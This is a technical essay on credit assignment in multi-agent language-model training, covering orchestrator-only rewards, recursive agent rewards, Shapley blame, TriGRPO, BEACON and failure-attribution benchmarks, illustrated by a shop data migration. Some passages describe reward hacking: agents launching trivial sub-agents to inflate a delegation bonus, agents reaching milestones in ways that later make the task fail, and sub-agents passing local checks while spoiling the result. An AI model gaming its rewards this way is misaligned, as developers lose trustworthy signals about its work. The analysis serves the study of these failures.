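The orchestrator still loses reward when other agents make mistakes. With the shop's pass rate of 95% for each part, even a perfect plan fails in about 19 of 100 attempts. These failures happen at a steady rate, so they average out over many attempts. But the orchestrator can't improve the sub-agents, so it can raise the success rate above 81% only by working around their mistakes, for example by asking for a second attempt or having another sub-agent check the result.

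Moonshot kept the design for K2.6, training only the orchestrator. Kimi's help page *K2.6 Agent Swarm* describes this as "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach" and gives clear accountability and stable training as reasons. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains only the orchestrator. Its reward combines task performance, the cost of the work and "completeness", which measures whether plans are well formed and the agents can carry them out. A plan for the shop could score well on completeness even if it omitted the unit the prices are in.

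### What the agent swarm gained

*Kimi K2.5* compares the orchestrator and its sub-agents with the same model working alone:

| Benchmark | Single agent | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's in-house tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

BrowseComp contains questions that take many web searches to answer. WideSearch requires large tables of facts, and its score penalizes both missing and wrong entries. On WideSearch, the sub-agents also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster.

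Much of the 17.8-point improvement on BrowseComp may come from being able to work through more text. The single agent automatically failed any task that outgrew its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. When the software instead cleared the agent's history each time it grew too long, the single agent scored 74.9%, which reduces the improvement to 3.5 points.

The paper has no ablation that isolates the effect of the reward mix. It reports no run without the parallel or finish term, none with fixed weights and none in which the sub-agents also learn. It also doesn't test an untrained orchestrator, so the gains could come from the sub-agents, the training or both. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the full details of the algorithm are not public, so other researchers would find it hard to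 fill these gaps.

### A reward for every agent in the tree

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model at every level. The agent works by writing Python code, and it can call a function that starts another copy of itself on a subtask. That copy can start further copies, up to a fixed depth, so an attempt forms a tree with the original task at the root and one agent at each node.

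Every agent in the tree earns

*R* = *s* + λ × (average *s* of its immediate children),

where *s* is its success at its own task, from 0 to 1. The second term is a bonus for delegating well, and it is zero for an agent without children.

For example, suppose the root agent in the shop delegates to a data agent, an interface agent and a report agent, and the data agent delegates the schema and the import. The import agent fails, but the data agent repairs the import itself and the finished system works. With λ at 0.4, the rewards are:

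| Agent | Own success | Children's success | Reward | Advantage | Depth weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 3 of 3 | 1.4 | +0.6 | 2 |
| Data | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1.2 | +0.4 | 0.67 |
| Interface | 1 | – | 1 | +0.2 | 0.67 |
| Report | 1 | – | 1 | +0.2 | 0.67 |
| Schema | 1 | – | 1 | +0.2 | 1 |
| Import | 0 | – | 0 | −0.8 | 1 |

The failed import lowers the data agent's bonus but not the root's, because the bonus covers only immediate children.

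To get a baseline for the advantages, Gandhi and colleagues grow eight trees for each task. The baseline for every agent in a tree is the average root reward of the other seven trees. GRPO's usual baseline doesn't work here because agents invent their own subtasks, so the same subtask rarely appears in two trees. The table uses an assumed baseline of 0.8.

This baseline can give an agent a negative advantage even when it succeeds. If the other seven roots all earn 1.4, an agent without children gets an advantage of −0.4 when it succeeds and −1.4 when it fails. The paper proves that the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, so the only harm is extra noise.

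The last column corrects for crowded levels. If a batch has *N* agents on *D* + 1 levels, and *N*(*d*) of them are on level *d*, each agent on that level gets a weight of

*w*(*d*) = *N* ÷ ((*D* + 1) × *N*(*d*)).

In the example, six agents work on three levels, so each level has a total weight of 2. The weighting matters more in wide trees. If a root agent had 50 children and no grandchildren, it would account for only 2% of the update without the weighting and half with it.

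### Three benchmarks and their graders

Gandhi and colleagues trained recursive agents and single agents on three kinds of task:

| Benchmark | Grader for subtasks | λ | Single agent | Recursive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth | Exact check by a program | 0 | 73% | 96% |
| Oolong-Real | GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.203 | 0.320 |
| DeepDive | GPT-5-mini | 0 | 24% | 40% |

In TextCraft-Synth, a game based on Minecraft crafting, the agent makes an item from ingredients that it may have to make first. Oolong-Real asks questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games and gives partial credit. DeepDive has questions that require a chain of web searches. The researchers used a 30-billion-parameter model for Oolong-Real and a 4-billion-parameter model for the other two. They used the delegation bonus only for Oolong-Real, to help training get started.

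The improvement was largest on hard crafting tasks. Both agents trained only on medium tasks, but the recursive agent solved 88% of the hard ones and the single agent solved 20%. Even with 25 tries at each hard task, the single agent solved only 48% of them at least once. The recursive agent also finished hard tasks 2.5 times faster, because it ran most of its sub-agents in parallel.

On DeepDive, each search depends on the one before, and the recursive agent took 18 times as long on questions that both agents answered. The improvement from 24% (12 correct answers) to 40% (20) is also uncertain because the benchmark has only 50 test questions. On an easier task, finding a single email in an inbox, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

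Training accounts for much of the improvement. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the crafting experiment with an even harder level added to the benchmark. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 26% of the tasks when it could delegate but had not been trained to do so, and 69% after Recursive Agent Optimization.

Grading was harder for the AI graders than for the crafting program. For a whole DeepDive question, GPT-5-mini compared the agent's answer with the correct one. A subtask that an agent had invented had no correct answer, so the grader had to judge the response without one. Its instructions also told it to fail an agent that passed almost its whole task on to a child, even if the final answer was right. In Oolong-Real, the grader had to fail agents that searched the transcript for matching text instead of reading it. Rules like these can discourage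 only the shortcuts that the developer has thought of.

### Testing the local grades and the bonus

Where no grader for subtasks exists, the method can use the root's success in place of each sub-agent's own. Gandhi and colleagues compared the two on medium crafting tasks, with and without the depth weighting. The table gives success rates after 100 training steps:

| What sub-agents earn reward for | With depth weighting | Without |
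|---|---|---|
| Their own success | 89% | 75% |
| The root's success | 79% | 61% |

Local grades added 10 to 14 percentage points, and depth weighting added 14 to 18. But crafting suits local grades unusually well. The program can check exactly whether an agent has made an item, and any recipe that needs the item can use it, whereas an import can pass its check with prices in the wrong unit. Agents do share their ingredients, though, so one could use up what another needs. The comparison therefore shows how much accurate local grades can help when the parts fit together, but it is weak evidence about tasks where they may not.

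A second experiment tested the delegation bonus. When the bonus grew with the *number* of successful children, the root agent began launching many sub-agents on easy, unnecessary tasks. Training steps grew longer, and the success rate dropped sharply after step 40. When the bonus depended on the children's success *rate*, as in the formula above, training stayed stable for all 50 steps.

An agent can also exploit the rate by delegating a single trivial subtask, which gets it the full bonus. If one of two real subtasks fails, adding eight trivial ones that succeed raises the rate from 50% to 90%. The finish term in Kimi K2.5's reward has the same weakness, although the term's weight falls to zero. Gandhi and colleagues did not report this behaviour, but 50 steps may be too few for it to develop.

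### One accepted error under both rewards

Suppose the agent in charge delegates the shop's four parts directly. All four pass their checks, but the finished system fails because the import left the prices in cents. The table shows each agent's advantage. It assumes that λ is 0 in the recursive system, that Kimi K2.5's extra weights have reached zero, and that the baseline is 0.6, since 60 of 100 attempts produce a working system.

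| Agent | Kimi K2.5 | Recursive, own checks | Recursive, root's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in charge | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Import | no update | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Report | no update | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Schema and interface, each | no update | +0.4 | −0.6 |

In Kimi K2.5, only the orchestrator is penalized for the failure. This is reasonable here, because the fault lies between two parts and only the orchestrator deals with both. It can learn to state the unit in both assignments, or to have a sub-agent compare the year's revenue with the old system's. But the import agent never learns to check the unit itself, so the same error can return if the orchestrator leaves the instruction out of the next job. And if the import agent drops rows whenever it converts prices, better instructions may not help.

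In the recursive system with local checks, the import agent gets +0.4 whether or not the finished system works. Training discourages the root's plan while reinforcing the import that spoiled the result. All the agents share one set of parameters, so both changes affect the same model. The root may learn to give better instructions, but training doesn't reward the import agent for doing more than its check requires.

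Turning on the delegation bonus also weakens the signal to the root. With λ at 0.4, the root receives 0.4 for the accepted error but only 0.3 if one part fails its check, so an undetected fault gives it a higher reward than a detected one. In the weighted average discussed earlier, the whole-task result has a weight of about 0.71 in the root's reward and zero in the import agent's.

Grading every agent by the root's success removes the reward for the faulty import, but it also penalizes the sound parts. In the earlier tree, this grading would reward the failed import, because the data agent repaired it and the system worked.

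### What frozen sub-agents and local grades cost

*WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on the drawbacks of freezing some agents, because it trained a lead agent and its sub-agents together to fill in tables of facts. All agents in an attempt shared one 4-billion-parameter model and received the same advantage, based on the finished table. On WideSearch, this training raised the score for individual entries from 31.2% to 40.0%, although only 0.4% of the tables were entirely correct.

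The researchers then put the trained model in one role and the untrained model in the other. Using the trained model as either the lead agent or the sub-agents improved the entry score by about the same amount, and using it for both worked best. For complete rows, trained sub-agents helped more than a trained lead agent. A developer who freezes the sub-agents may therefore miss much of the possible improvement. This evidence is indirect, because the trained model had practised both roles, and a lead agent that trains with frozen sub-agents might learn to make up for their weaknesses.

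Training all the agents on a shared reward brings back the problem that led the Kimi Team to freeze its sub-agents. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the shared reward whether a failure came from a bad plan or a sub-agent's mistake. They also limited their system to two levels because deeper delegation made training unstable. Gandhi and colleagues trained with up to six levels of delegation below the root on the crafting tasks. Their local grades and depth weighting may have made this possible, but their tasks differed too much from Xu and colleagues' tasks to be sure.

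Local grading can also take a lot of compute. Lyu and colleagues ran Recursive Agent Optimization on TextWorld-Sync, a text game in which agents share one environment and may compete for its resources. No program could check the subtasks, so a language model graded them. Over 400 updates, it made about 148,000 judgements, or 370 per update, and read 634 million tokens.

The trained agents solved 52% of the tasks overall, but only 20% of the hard ones and 3% of the hardest. Lyu and colleagues object that a grade for each agent shows whether it solved its subtask, but not whether that subtask was worth creating. They added a separate reward for each decision to delegate:

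delegation reward = root's success × share of the tree's childless agents working under that delegation.

In the example tree, the data agent's branch contains two of the four childless agents, so the decision to create the data agent earns 0.5 if the system works. In an accepted error, that decision earns nothing, no matter how many checks the branch has passed.

The effect of this reward depended on the rest of the training. On top of ordinary Recursive Agent Optimization, it made almost no difference to overall success in either game. Lyu and colleagues' own method also has the parent write weighted criteria for each subtask in advance, and trains it to write criteria that match verified results. With those changes in place, the delegation reward had a clear effect on TextWorld-Sync:

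| Difficulty | Without delegation reward | With delegation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 98% |
| Medium | 93% | 85% |
| Hard | 46% | 54% |
| Hardest | 5% | 23% |

On the crafting tasks, where the parts fit together more easily, overall success hardly changed. This suggests that linking delegation to the final result helps most when the parts interact, but the evidence comes from one small model in two artificial games. The sub-agents' own rewards still have the earlier problem. Lyu and colleagues note that a sub-agent can earn positive credit in a tree that fails.

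Kimi K2.5 and Recursive Agent Optimization both use a grade for every finished task, but they would respond differently if a developer graded only one in ten. In Kimi K2.5, once the weights on its extra rewards reach zero, the orchestrator would learn nothing from the other nine. In the recursive system, agents with their own checks could keep learning from every attempt, provided the software graded enough roots for each task to calculate a baseline. But the audit rate wouldn't change those agents' rewards, so the import agent would still earn full reward for prices in cents even if the developer graded every migration.

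## Passing a whole-task failure back to the parts

A failing grade on the whole task does not show which part to change. Kimi K2.5 avoids this problem by training only the orchestrator. A developer who trains the parts has to decide how much reward each one should lose.

Suppose all four parts of the shop's migration pass their checks, but the monthly reports don't match the old system's. The import writes dates with the day first, so 3 April becomes 03/04. The report reads the month first and counts that day's orders under 4 March. The schema and the interface are correct, and changing either the import or the report would fix the problem.

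### Charging every part in full

The simplest method gives all four parts the whole task's failing grade, as Recursive Agent Optimization does when it uses the root's success to grade every agent. This requires no further grading, but the schema and the interface lose reward even though they didn't cause the failure.

Over many attempts, the same kind of schema also appears in systems that work, so its gains and losses cancel out, but this can take a long time. Suppose half of the schemas store customer names in one column and half in two, and the choice makes no difference. After *n* whole-task grades, the measured difference in success between the two designs has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(0.96 ÷ *n*). Reducing the margin to 10 percentage points takes about 370 grades. If the model uses two columns only when it also writes day-first dates, the grades alone can never separate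 the effects of the two habits.

Economists have an argument for penalizing everyone anyway. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) considered a group whose members choose their effort privately, so pay can depend only on their joint output. If the members share all of that output among themselves, no way of dividing it makes them all work as hard as would be best for the group.

For example, suppose four workers produce 100 units and divide them equally, and each would give up 15 units to avoid working. One of them could work less, which would be worth 8 units to him but would lower output by 10. The group would be worse off, but his share would fall by only 2.5. To deter him, his pay has to fall by more than 8. Because nobody knows who worked less, all four need the same cut, so total pay has to fall by more than 32 when output has fallen by only 10.

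*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on the proof, gives a scheme that works if the group can give up part of its output. Each member gets a fixed sum if output reaches the target, and nothing otherwise. If that sum is 20, a member who works less saves 8 but loses 20. The 20 units left over go to someone outside the team, which is one reason Holmstrom thought firms with outside owners could do better than partnerships.

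A developer has no such budget to balance, because reward is only a number, but the argument still matters when the developer splits a reward among the parts. Suppose a shortcut raises the import's own reward by 0.1 and lowers the share of working systems by 30 percentage points. If the four parts divide a whole-task reward of 1 equally, the import loses an average of 0.075 from its share, so the shortcut still raises its total reward. If each part gets the full reward, the import loses an average of 0.3, and the shortcut lowers its total.

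Training meets only some of the conditions behind Holmstrom's result. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that the result assumes that people are indifferent to risk and that output depends only on effort, with no random error. The group must also commit to giving up output that it would later prefer to share. Training software can easily keep such a commitment, but random error is common, so careful parts will often lose reward because of it.

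Even when the scheme works, hard work may not be the only stable outcome, because a member who expects a colleague to slack has less reason to try. The survey *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) also names free riding and multiple equilibria as the weaknesses of paying for joint results. The date fault shows how training can have more than one stable outcome. Either format works if both parts use it. If half of all reports read the day first, day-first and month-first imports each work half the time, and the shared grade favours neither. Once 60% of reports read the month first, month-first imports succeed more often, and training can push both parts toward that format.

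Rasmusen also shows that a team whose members dislike risk can keep all its output and still deter slacking by punishing members at random. The most effective version punishes everyone except one randomly chosen member. A model in training has no dislike of risk, so penalizing parts at random would only add noise.

### Replacing parts and grading again

The developer can test a part by replacing it with another version and grading the system again. Testing all four parts this way takes four more whole-task grades, or 160 units. Suppose the new import spells out the month and the new report can detect which date format it receives. Replacing either one fixes the system, while replacing the schema or the interface changes nothing. The developer can then rule out the schema and the interface, but can't tell from this test whether to blame the import or the report.

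The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the blame between them. It considers every order in which the developer could replace the four parts one by one, and in each order it blames the part whose replacement makes the system work. The import is replaced before the report in half of the 24 orders and after it in the other half, so each gets half the blame and the sound parts get none.

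An exact calculation can require results for all 16 combinations of old and new parts. The developer already knows that the old system fails and the new one works, so 14 combinations remain to be graded, which takes 560 units. With ten parts, 1,022 combinations would remain.

The answer also depends on where the replacements come from:

| Replacement parts | New import only | New report only | Both new | Blame for import / report |
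|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able to handle either format | works | works | works | ½ / ½ |
| From a day-first system | fails | works | works | 0 / 1 |
| From a month-first system | works | fails | works | 1 / 0 |
| From a year-first system | fails | fails | works | ½ / ½ |

When the replacement parts come from a single working system, all the blame can fall on one side just because the other side happens to use that system's format. In the last row, replacing one part at a time finds no fault. The same happens when a system has two separate faults.

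Splitting the penalty between the parts can also make each share too small to deter a shortcut, for the reason Holmstrom gave. Either part could have prevented the failure, so once the tests have identified both, there is a good case for giving each the full penalty.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, build a similar test into training, but they replace single actions. Their method, TriGRPO, works as follows on household tasks:

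1. The agent starts eight attempts at a task, and the software stores the actions of any that succeed.
2. When another attempt reaches a state that a successful one passed through, but is about to act differently, the software starts a branch.
3. The branch takes the successful action, and the agent then continues on its own.
4. The branch's advantage is its outcome minus the outcome of the attempt it split from, which is +1, 0 or −1.

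The agent learns the substituted action itself by imitation.

The paper proves that copying an action from a success never hurts on average if the two states match exactly. Suppose the agent chooses equally often between an action that succeeds 20% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time, so its overall success rate is 40%. Three quarters of its successes used the better action, so copying from a random success raises the rate to 50%. But a single comparison between the branch and the original attempt is unreliable. If their outcomes are independent, only the branch succeeds 30% of the time, only the original succeeds 20% of the time, and the rest are ties.

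On ALFWorld, a 3-billion-parameter agent trained this way succeeded on 93.8% of tasks, compared with 72.9% for GRPO. Most of the improvement came from a different component, which compares each attempt with past results on the same and related tasks, so the agent can learn even when every attempt in a group fails. Removing that component lowered the success rate by 12 points, while removing the branch comparison lowered it by 4 points, or about five of the 128 test tasks.

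TriGRPO also needs an environment that the software can reset to an earlier state. A copy of the shop's database makes that possible, but two agents writing code will probably reach exactly the same state much less often than two agents in a text game.

### Asking a model to find the fault

A developer might ask a language model to read the record of a failed attempt and name the part at fault, since this takes far fewer resources than replaying a year of orders. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When, which contains records of failed runs by teams of agents, labeled with the agent and step that caused the failure.

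Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested more recent models on it. The short runs averaged 9 steps and the long ones 29:

| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
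| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages imply only 63 short and 28 long test runs, so the ranking of the models means little. Stronger models have also appeared since.

A model's internal activations can contain information that its answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The classifier found the right step in 48% of the short runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. However, training the classifier requires labelled failures, and the researchers tried it only on small models.

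More complete records make diagnosis easier. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs and recorded what each agent received as well as what it wrote. An AI agent that could search these records and knew the correct answer to the task identified the component at fault in 66% of runs and the step at fault in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the agent rerun the system from a suspected step raised its step accuracy only from 30% to 33%.

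The best way to read a record differed between the two benchmarks. Going through it step by step was better for finding the faulty step on Who&When, while reading everything at once was better on Chen and colleagues' runs, with 28% against 17%.

People don't always agree on what caused a failure either. The annotators of these runs scored 0.72 for agreement on the component and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a later agent was supposed to catch the first mistake and missed it, they blamed that agent instead of the one that made the mistake. In the shop, the agent in charge would be at fault for the date error if its instructions told it to compare the formats.

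For training, the distribution of wrong diagnoses across parts matters as much as their number. Suppose one of four parts is at fault, and a model identifies it 66% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. With a penalty of 1, the faulty part loses 0.66 on average and each of the others loses about 0.11, which is much more precise than penalizing all four.

But a model that diagnoses failures might always blame the report, because the wrong figures appear there. More attempts would not correct this bias, whereas if all the parts shared the penalty, mistaken blame on a sound part would eventually average out. The developer could treat the model's diagnoses as predictions and correct them by running replacement tests on a random sample of failures, much as audits can correct predicted grades.

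### Dividing the reward among subtasks

Terzolo and colleagues have the model in training diagnose its own attempts. The developer first writes a fixed list of subtasks and gives each a weight. For ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, the list has six entries, including identifying the objects needed (20%) and applying the right scientific principles (15%). Training then repeats five steps:

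1. The model makes six attempts at a task, and the environment gives each a reward *R*.
2. The model grades each attempt from 1 to 5 on every subtask. It also names the "pivot", the step that decided how that subtask turned out.
3. For up to three of the worst attempts, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, chooses a step to restart from and tries again. The retries join the group.
4. The software divides each attempt's reward among the subtasks.
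5. It compares each share with the group's average for that subtask, multiplies the difference by the subtask's weight and applies the result mainly to the steps around the pivot.

The division in the fourth step is

share of a subtask = *R* × (its grade − 1) ÷ (sum of all grades, each minus 1).

For example, suppose a task has only two subtasks, gathering objects and reasoning, and two attempts each earn 0.4. The first attempt gathers badly and reasons well, with grades of 2 and 4, so its shares are 0.1 and 0.3. The second has the opposite grades and shares. If these two were the whole group, GRPO would give both an advantage of zero. When the reward is split, the average share is 0.2, so before weighting, gathering gets −0.1 in the first attempt and +0.1 in the second, and reasoning gets the reverse.

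The shares always add up to *R*, so the model can't increase its reward by grading itself generously. But this also means doing one subtask worse increases the credit for the others. With a reward of 1, grades of 5 and 5 give two shares of 0.5, while grades of 5 and 3 give 0.67 and 0.33.

The rule is also less useful for complete failures. If *R* is 0, every share is 0, whatever the grades. In the shop, the schema's share would be 0 even if its own grade were perfect. All four parts would fall below the average share of a group with some working systems, and only the pivots would help identify which part caused the failure. The part grades could be more useful if the whole-task grade gave partial credit, such as the fraction of monthly reports that match.

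Terzolo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks and compared the results with GRPO:

| Task | Turn limit | Improvement in reward | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 26.7% ± 4.8% | 11% less |
| FrozenLake, crossing a grid without falling into holes | 10 | 11.7% ± 3.8% | 139% more |
| HotpotQA, questions that need facts from several articles | 5 | 1.9% ± 5.1% | 126% more |
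| DeepResearch, long research reports | 10 | 0.7% ± 1.7% | 64% more |

The method gained 11.5 points on ScienceWorld and 9.8 on FrozenLake. It helped most where attempts often did well on one subtask and badly on another, and where the pivots were far apart. In ScienceWorld, the pivots ranged from about turn 2 to turn 13. Retries also saved time there because they reused the first part of a long attempt.

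These improvements include the effects of the retries and of extra training on the successful ones, so they don't measure the divided reward alone. The margins reflect the choice of test tasks but not variation between training runs. On the three shorter tasks, GRPO could also have completed many more steps in the same time.

Each task's subtask list took several revisions. Terzolo and colleagues recommend subtasks that follow one another in time, because broad skills such as reasoning and tool use tend to share a pivot, where their advantages can cancel out. The shop's four parts fit this advice, but none covers the agreement between the import and the report.

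### Keeping a late failure from penalizing early work

On long tasks, a late mistake can penalize many good early steps. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured this in GRPO training on ALFWorld. They looked at actions the agent took in identical states in different attempts. At the peak, over 40% of these actions gained credit in some attempts and lost it in others. Between 39% and 47% of attempts reached at least one subgoal but failed the task, and earned the same zero reward as attempts that achieved nothing.

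Their method, BEACON, splits each attempt at milestones, which are changes a program can detect, such as picking up an object or heating it. Every step on the way to a milestone earns a reward, which shrinks by 5% for each step further away. The software compares these rewards only with those of other attempts that reached the same milestone. Each step's advantage is then

*A* = *A*(whole attempt) + λ*A*(segment), with λ = 1.

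A failure after the third milestone doesn't change the segment term for the steps before that milestone. But the whole-attempt term still penalizes those steps, so their combined advantage is positive only if their segment advantage is larger than the penalty.

The benefit was greatest on long tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with BEACON succeeded on 92.9% of long ALFWorld tasks, compared with 53.5% for GRPO. On short tasks, the figures were 96.8% and 76.7%. When the software missed half of the milestones, overall success fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, still 10 points above GRPO.

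Another test in the paper gives direct evidence of the danger in part-level rewards. When the researchers removed the whole-attempt term, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%, below GRPO's 72.8%. The agent could earn reward by reaching milestones in ways that later made the task fail. On WebShop, where the milestones match the final goal more closely, success without the term was 67.9%, above GRPO's 56.8%.

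BEACON assumes that once the agent reaches a milestone, it hardly matters how it got there. This is reasonable for picking up a mug, but in the shop, passing the row-count check would be a milestone for the import, and imports with either date format would reach it. The segment term would treat both formats alike and shield the import from the penalty for a failure it helped cause.

### Finding the fault when few attempts are graded

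Random grading makes all of this harder because the developer sees fewer failures. Of the 21 accepted errors in 100 migrations, a 10% audit finds about two. The audits themselves take 400 units, and locating the faults can take almost as much again or far more:

| Method | Extra grades per caught failure | Extra checking per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Charge every part | 0 | 0 units |
| Replace one part at a time | 4 | 336 units |
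| Grade every combination | 14 | 1,176 units |

The 336 units for replacement tests would be enough for about eight more audits, raising the audit rate from 10% to 18%. The developer therefore has to choose between finding more failures and learning more from each one.

Penalizing every part avoids the extra grading but takes longer to show that sound work was not at fault. At a 10% audit rate, the 370 grades needed to compare the two schema designs would take 3,700 attempts. With 64 attempts per batch, that is about 58 batches, and the model changes after each one. If the software also increases the penalties to make up for unaudited attempts, a sound schema in an audited failure receives a single penalty ten times as large.

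BEACON and TriGRPO both use an outcome for every attempt. For an ungraded attempt, BEACON would have only its milestone rewards, and those alone did badly on ALFWorld. TriGRPO needs the outcomes of both the branch and the attempt it split from. If the software graded each with a separate 10% chance, only 1% of pairs would have both outcomes, so the software would have to select whole pairs for grading.

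A single caught failure can still be useful if someone traces it to its cause. The developer could then add a subtask check that compares the import's date format with the report's. The check would take few resources and apply to every later attempt, but it would catch only that fault.
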